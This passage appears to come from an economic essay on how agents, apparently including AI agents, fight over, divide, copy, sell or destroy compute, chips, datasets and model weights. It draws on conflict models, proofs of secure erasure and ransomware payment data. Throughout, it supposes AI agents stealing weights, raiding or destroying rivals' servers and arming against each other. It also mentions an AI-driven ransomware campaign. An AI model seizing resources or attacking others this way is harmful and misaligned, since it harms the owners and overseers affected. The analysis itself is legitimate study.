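The study is relevant to the example of the two agents with a better algorithm. When compute becomes more valuable, an agent can win more by fighting, as with oil, but it also gives up more if it fights with its own compute, as with coffee. In the example, these two effects cancel out. If an agent fights with cheap hired help or stolen compute, the first effect is stronger and it fights more. The study doesn't test the difference between seizing and copying, because coffee and oil are both rivalrous.

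In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied whether conquerors benefit from occupying industrial economies, using cases that included Nazi rule in western Europe and Soviet rule in eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless conqueror could extract a great deal, because factories stayed where they were and most people kept working to support themselves.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, argued that this had become less true of the most advanced economies. Multinational companies spread production over many countries, so a conqueror captures only some stages of it. Foreign investors may stay away, and the tight control that keeps a factory running can discourage the people who develop new products.

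An AI data centre has features of both kinds of economy. If a conqueror captured it with its power supply and weights intact, the models could keep running without their developers' cooperation, much as in Liberman's factories. But the owner might delete the weights before the capture and, with a copy stored elsewhere, would lose only the machines.

Replacing worn-out chips is closer to what Brooks describes, because making them takes equipment and expertise from several countries. The Match Act, one of the bills Eastland describes, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted chip-making machines. A conqueror could perhaps run a captured data centre for several years and still be unable to build another.

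## Dividing, sharing and giving back

Two sides can often avoid the losses of a fight by settling first. A settlement over a block of GPU time has to divide it between them, but a settlement over a dataset can give each side a full copy.

In the earlier model of two agents with 100 units of resources each, if output can be seized, each agent gets 50 if both arm and 100 if neither does. If output can be copied without harming the owner, each gets 120 if both arm and 200 if they exchange copies instead.

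The second agreement is also easier to keep, because an agent gains nothing by breaking it. An agent that accepts a harmless copy and then hides its own work ends up with 200 units, the same as if it had shared. But if neither agent has weapons and the output can be seized, an agent that secretly makes a single weapon can take nearly all 200 units.

### Settling under threat

Agents that can't trust each other to disarm may still settle. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each side first chooses its weapons, then the two bargain over the output, and either can break off the talks and fight. A fight destroys some of the output, leaving a fraction f for the winner.

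One way to settle is to divide the output in proportion to weapons. The two sides then arm as heavily as they would for war, because each weapon increases a side's share of the output just as it would increase its chance of winning. They avoid only the destruction. Alternatively, each side can get what it would expect from a fight plus half of what they save by not fighting. Weapons then matter less, and with the ratio rule and equal resources of R:

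weapons = fR/(1 + f)

payoff = R/(1 + f)

The table gives each side's payoff for R = 100.

| Output that would survive a fight | Fight | Divide by weapons | Split the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 40 | 50 | 56 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 67 |
| 20% | 10 | 50 | 83 |

When the sides split the savings from not fighting, they do better if a fight would be more destructive, because they gain less by threatening one. But they still waste some resources on weapons, because weapons make the other side keep the agreement.

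Dividing the prize can also put it to better use. Suppose two agents each have a 50-megawatt power connection and are fighting over chips that need 100 megawatts in total. The winner could run only half the chips, but if the agents split them equally, they could run them all.

Fights can happen anyway. Garfinkel and Skaperdas extend a simpler version of the model to two periods, in which the loser of a fight disappears and the winner no longer needs weapons. If the sides are equally armed and care as much about the second period as the first, both prefer to fight when fighting would destroy less than a fifth of the prize.

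*Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2015) models two groups contesting land over an unlimited number of periods. Open conflict is always a possible equilibrium in their model, since one side can start it alone. Settlement can fail even when it would make both groups better off, because one may gain by secretly arming more heavily and attacking.

These results depend on a victory that lasts. In the second model, whoever wins once keeps all the land forever without needing more weapons. Someone who captures a cluster of chips would probably still have to guard it, and copying a file leaves the owner with the original.

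### Which prizes can be divided

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when a bargain would leave both better off. He gave three possible reasons. The states may have private information and a motive to bluff, they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain, or the prize may be impossible to divide. He thought the last was the least convincing, because one side can usually compensate the other with something else.

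Most of the rivalrous resources are easy to divide. Two agents can split money to the cent, meter electricity and schedule GPU time. Half a cluster may be too small for a big training run, but the agents can take turns using the whole cluster. They can't split a place in the queue for a grid connection, but one can buy out the other.

Control of a cryptocurrency address is harder to share, because anyone with the private key can spend the whole balance. Two people who share a key can move half the coins to a separate address, or use an address that requires both their signatures for every payment.

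Half of a file of weights would be useless, but nobody needs to divide the file because it can be copied. Two parties can't both be the sole holder of the weights, so the value of exclusivity is rivalrous even though the weights themselves are nonrival.

Even so, they can bargain over it. In the textbook market used earlier, a company that would earn 100 as the only seller earns 44 if it has one competitor. Two companies with the same model would together earn 89 if both sold it, and 100 if one paid the other to stay out. Any payment between 44 and 56 would benefit both, though their customers would pay more and competition law may forbid the deal.

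### Why an owner may refuse to share

When copying does some harm, two agents that share everything each get 200 − 100λ, where λ is the loss share. The table compares this with what they get by keeping their work to themselves and by fighting, in the version of the model where the same weapons serve for attack and defence.

| Loss share (λ) | Both share | Neither shares or fights | Both fight |
|---|---|---|---|
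| 0 | 200 | 100 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 175 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 100 | 83 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 100 | 21 |

Sharing is better than staying apart as long as λ is below 1. But when λ is 0.5, an agent that takes the other's file and withholds its own gets 200 instead of 150, so neither wants to go first. The agents can reduce this risk by exchanging a dataset a few records at a time, which limits what an agent can gain by cheating. This doesn't work as well for weights, because an incomplete file is of little use and the agent that receives its last piece first can stop sending.

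If only one side has something to share, it can sell a copy. If a copy of a file is worth 100 to the buyer and the owner would lose 10 by selling it, any price between 10 and 100 suits both. The threat of theft lowers the price. By the formulas for a single raid, the buyer could expect to gain about 83 by trying to steal the file, so it won't pay more than about 17. The owner would expect to lose almost 10 in a raid, so it would accept almost any payment to avoid one. If they split the savings from not fighting, the price is 8.7, less than the 10 the owner loses by selling.

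An owner also has to consider what the buyer could do with the knowledge in a later conflict. In the earlier example of an algorithm that doubles output, the finder loses much less than its rival gains from a copy, so a wide range of prices would leave both better off.

Knowledge of how to fight is different, because its owner can lose more by sharing it than a rival gains. Suppose two agents compete for compute worth 100 to each, and one knows a technique that doubles the effect of its effort. It expects to come out 44 ahead and its rival 11 ahead. If it shares the technique, each expects 25. The owner loses 19 and the rival gains only 14, so no price would suit both. Their combined gain falls because they are now evenly matched and put more effort into the fight.

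A sale of information can fail even when both sides would benefit. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have seen it, but then they already have it and don't need to pay. By contrast, a dealer can let a buyer test a server and take it back if the buyer decides against it.

Suppose a quarter of the datasets on offer are worth 100 to a buyer and the rest are worthless. A buyer who can't inspect them will pay no more than 25. If the owner of a good dataset loses 30 in exclusivity value by selling it, owners of good datasets will refuse that price, and a buyer who realizes this will pay nothing.

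AI companies partly avoid the problem by letting customers query a model without giving them the weights, although this makes distillation possible. An AI agent buying a dataset might also be able to send a program to inspect it on an isolated computer and report only whether it was worth the price. If the computer belonged to the buyer, the seller would need to know that no copy of the data stayed on it.

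### Returning a server and deleting a file

A thief can give back a stolen server, and the owner can check its serial number and test it. Stolen coins can go back to the owner's address, where anyone can see them on the blockchain. The thief can't return the hours of use but can pay for them. If a server that lasts four years is stolen new and returned after one, the owner gets back three quarters of its working life, plus whatever rent the two agree on.

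A thief who sends back a copied file gives the owner nothing new. The owner wants the thief to no longer have the file, and that requires deleting every copy the thief has.

In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik showed how to prove that a particular device has erased its memory. They focused on small devices such as sensors, whose owners may want to install new software remotely and be sure that no malicious code remains.

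The owner's computer sends the device enough random bits to fill all its writable memory. The device has to store them all before it sends any back. If they all come back correctly, the device had no room for anything else. A device that kept 100 bits of its old data would have to discard 100 of the random bits and guess them later, with less than one chance in 10³⁰ of getting them all right.

This proof doesn't depend on how much computing power a cheat has, but it is slow. Filling a server's 10 terabytes of storage over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than two hours, and reading the bits back would take as long again. Perito and Tsudik also describe a faster version in which the device returns a short value calculated from the bits, but the security of that version does depend on the cheat's computing power.

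Both versions assume that the owner knows how much memory the device has and that nobody has altered the hardware, since a hidden memory chip could hold the old data. The device also must not contact anyone else during the test, or it could store the random bits on another machine and fetch them when needed. Some later protocols time the replies so that a distant machine would answer too late.

Even a perfect proof covers only one device. If a thief copied the file to a memory stick yesterday, the server can pass the test today and the thief will still have the file. The test would be more useful for the buyer's isolated computer, if the owner could also be sure that nothing left the computer while it held the data.

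### What ransomware victims pay for

Criminals use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, and then offer to sell the key. Encryption makes a nonrival good seizable because it deprives the owner of the file. A backup that the criminals can't reach restores the owner's access.

Many gangs now copy the files as well, or only copy them, and threaten to publish them. A backup doesn't help against that threat. In return for the ransom, the gang promises to delete its copy and keep quiet. AI can apparently carry out such crimes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) mentions JadePuffer, a campaign identified in July that researchers believe was the first ransomware attack driven entirely by AI.

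Coveware helps victims respond to extortion. Its report for its parent company, Veeam, *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), points out that victims can check a decryption key immediately but usually can't verify that stolen data was deleted. Any "proof" of deletion covers only one copy.

A decryption key is also hard to sell twice to the same victim, who can use it to recover the files and then back them up. But a gang that keeps a copy of the files can charge the victim repeatedly not to publish them. A Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp about one victim who had to pay eight times (*「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想*, 2026).

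If buyers care about these differences, they should pay less often for the deletion of stolen data than for a decryption key. The available figures mostly agree with this, but they come from different groups of victims. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware in the previous year. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* gives Coveware's figures for the third quarter of 2025, and Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates the payment rate for a 2021 campaign in which the Cl0p gang stole data from users of Accellion software.

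| Victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|
| Sophos survey, files encrypted, 2025–26 | 48% |
| Coveware's cases, all types, third quarter of 2025 | 23% |
| Coveware's cases, theft only, third quarter of 2025 | 19% |
| Coveware's cases, all types, second quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Coveware's cases, theft only, second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Accellion campaign, theft only, 2021 | about 25% |

Coveware's overall payment rate is only four percentage points above its rate for theft alone, but the overall figure includes the theft-only cases, so the gap between theft and encryption must be wider. If half its cases in the second quarter of 2026 were theft only, for example, 23% of the other victims paid. Sophos's much higher figure covers a different group of companies, so it is not a good measure of the gap.

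Ransomware victims can still have reason to pay for a decryption key even if they have backups. Among victims surveyed by Sophos whose data was encrypted, the share that restored files from backups rose from 54% to 66% in a year, but the share that paid fell only from 49% to 48%. At least 14% must have done both in the second year. Restoring files can take a long time, and in more than a quarter of these attacks the criminals had also stolen data.

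Over a longer period, ransomware victims have become much less likely to pay. Coveware by Veeam reports that the share who paid fell from 77% to 20% between 2019 and 2025. These are Coveware's own cases, not a representative sample, and Veeam sells backup software. But Chainalysis, which analyzes blockchain payments, also put the rate low, at 28% for 2025, its lowest on record, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

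Victims have good reason to doubt a promise of deletion. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid the gang to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that many advisers had recommended paying because LockBit seemed to have a strong financial incentive to keep its word.

That incentive discourages a gang from publishing the data, because future victims would hear about it. It gives the gang much less reason to delete its copy, since victims can't tell whether it has. Reputation also matters less to gangs that don't last. Help Net Security reports that 117 gangs claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, and 51 of them had claimed none in the quarter before.

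Some gangs can't keep data secret even if they want to. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer data from the market intelligence company Klue. After someone reportedly paid for its deletion, a second group turned out to have samples of the data. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes how leaked chats from an extortion gang identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

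A gang can also take a victim's payment and then extort other people named in the stolen data. The South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a group called The Gentlemen to delete stolen files. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to get ransoms from them too.

Paying a ransom may still reduce the risk of a leak for a while. If a leak would cost a company $10 million and paying lowers the chance of one from 90% to 60%, paying is worth up to $3 million. Even such a poor guarantee could be worth buying for a business that depends on confidentiality. Silent Ransom Group, the gang whose chats leaked, got such large payments from law firms that the average ransom in Coveware's data rose to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, though the median was $150,000.

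Other victims refuse to pay and accept the leak. The Berlin state government turned down a demand for 30 bitcoin, and the Rhysida gang published more than 5 terabytes of the government's data. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler attacks that disrupt a victim's work, because charging victims to keep stolen data private has become less reliable.

### Destroying the machines that run a copy

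An owner who can't get a copied AI model back may still be able to stop the thief from running it. Seizing the thief's disk would give the owner a file it already has, and the thief might have another copy. But the thief needs chips and electricity to run any copy.

Capturing those chips would take a physical raid, but an attack over a network might damage them or cut off their power. (A remote off switch could have the same effect without breaking anything.)

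In the standard models, destruction counts against fighting because it leaves less for the winner. Here the owner can gain from destruction even if it captures nothing. In the market where a single seller earns 100 and two sellers earn 44 each, if the thief's servers are worth another 100, destroying them would restore the owner's monopoly and earn it 56 more. The thief would lose 144, made up of its 44 in earnings and the servers.

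The owner is now the raider and the thief is the guard. By the earlier formulas, the attack succeeds 28% of the time, and the owner expects to gain about 4 after subtracting what it spends on the attack. Together, the two expect to end up 65 worse off.

Seizing the servers intact would bring the owner 156. But suppose each unit of the thief's guarding counts as ten units against a physical raid, because walls and guards are harder to get past than a firewall. The raid then succeeds only 10% of the time, and the owner's expected gain is about 1.5. If each attack also had a fixed cost of 3, destruction would be worth trying but seizure would not.

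The owner gains much less if the thief can replace the machines. Suppose the thief has another copy of the weights and can rent new servers a quarter of the way through the model's useful life. Successfully destroying the machines then brings the owner only 14, and its expected gain after costs is about 0.2. Destruction is therefore more attractive when chips are scarce. It is also risky for an owner with many chips, because the thief can retaliate.

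The owner of stolen weights might gain more by threatening to destroy the thief's machines than by destroying them. The two sides could agree to limit how many of the thief's chips run the model, which would protect some of the owner's income and let the thief keep its machines. The limit would apply to chips rather than copies of the weights because inspectors can count the chips in a building, but the thief can't prove how many copies it has.
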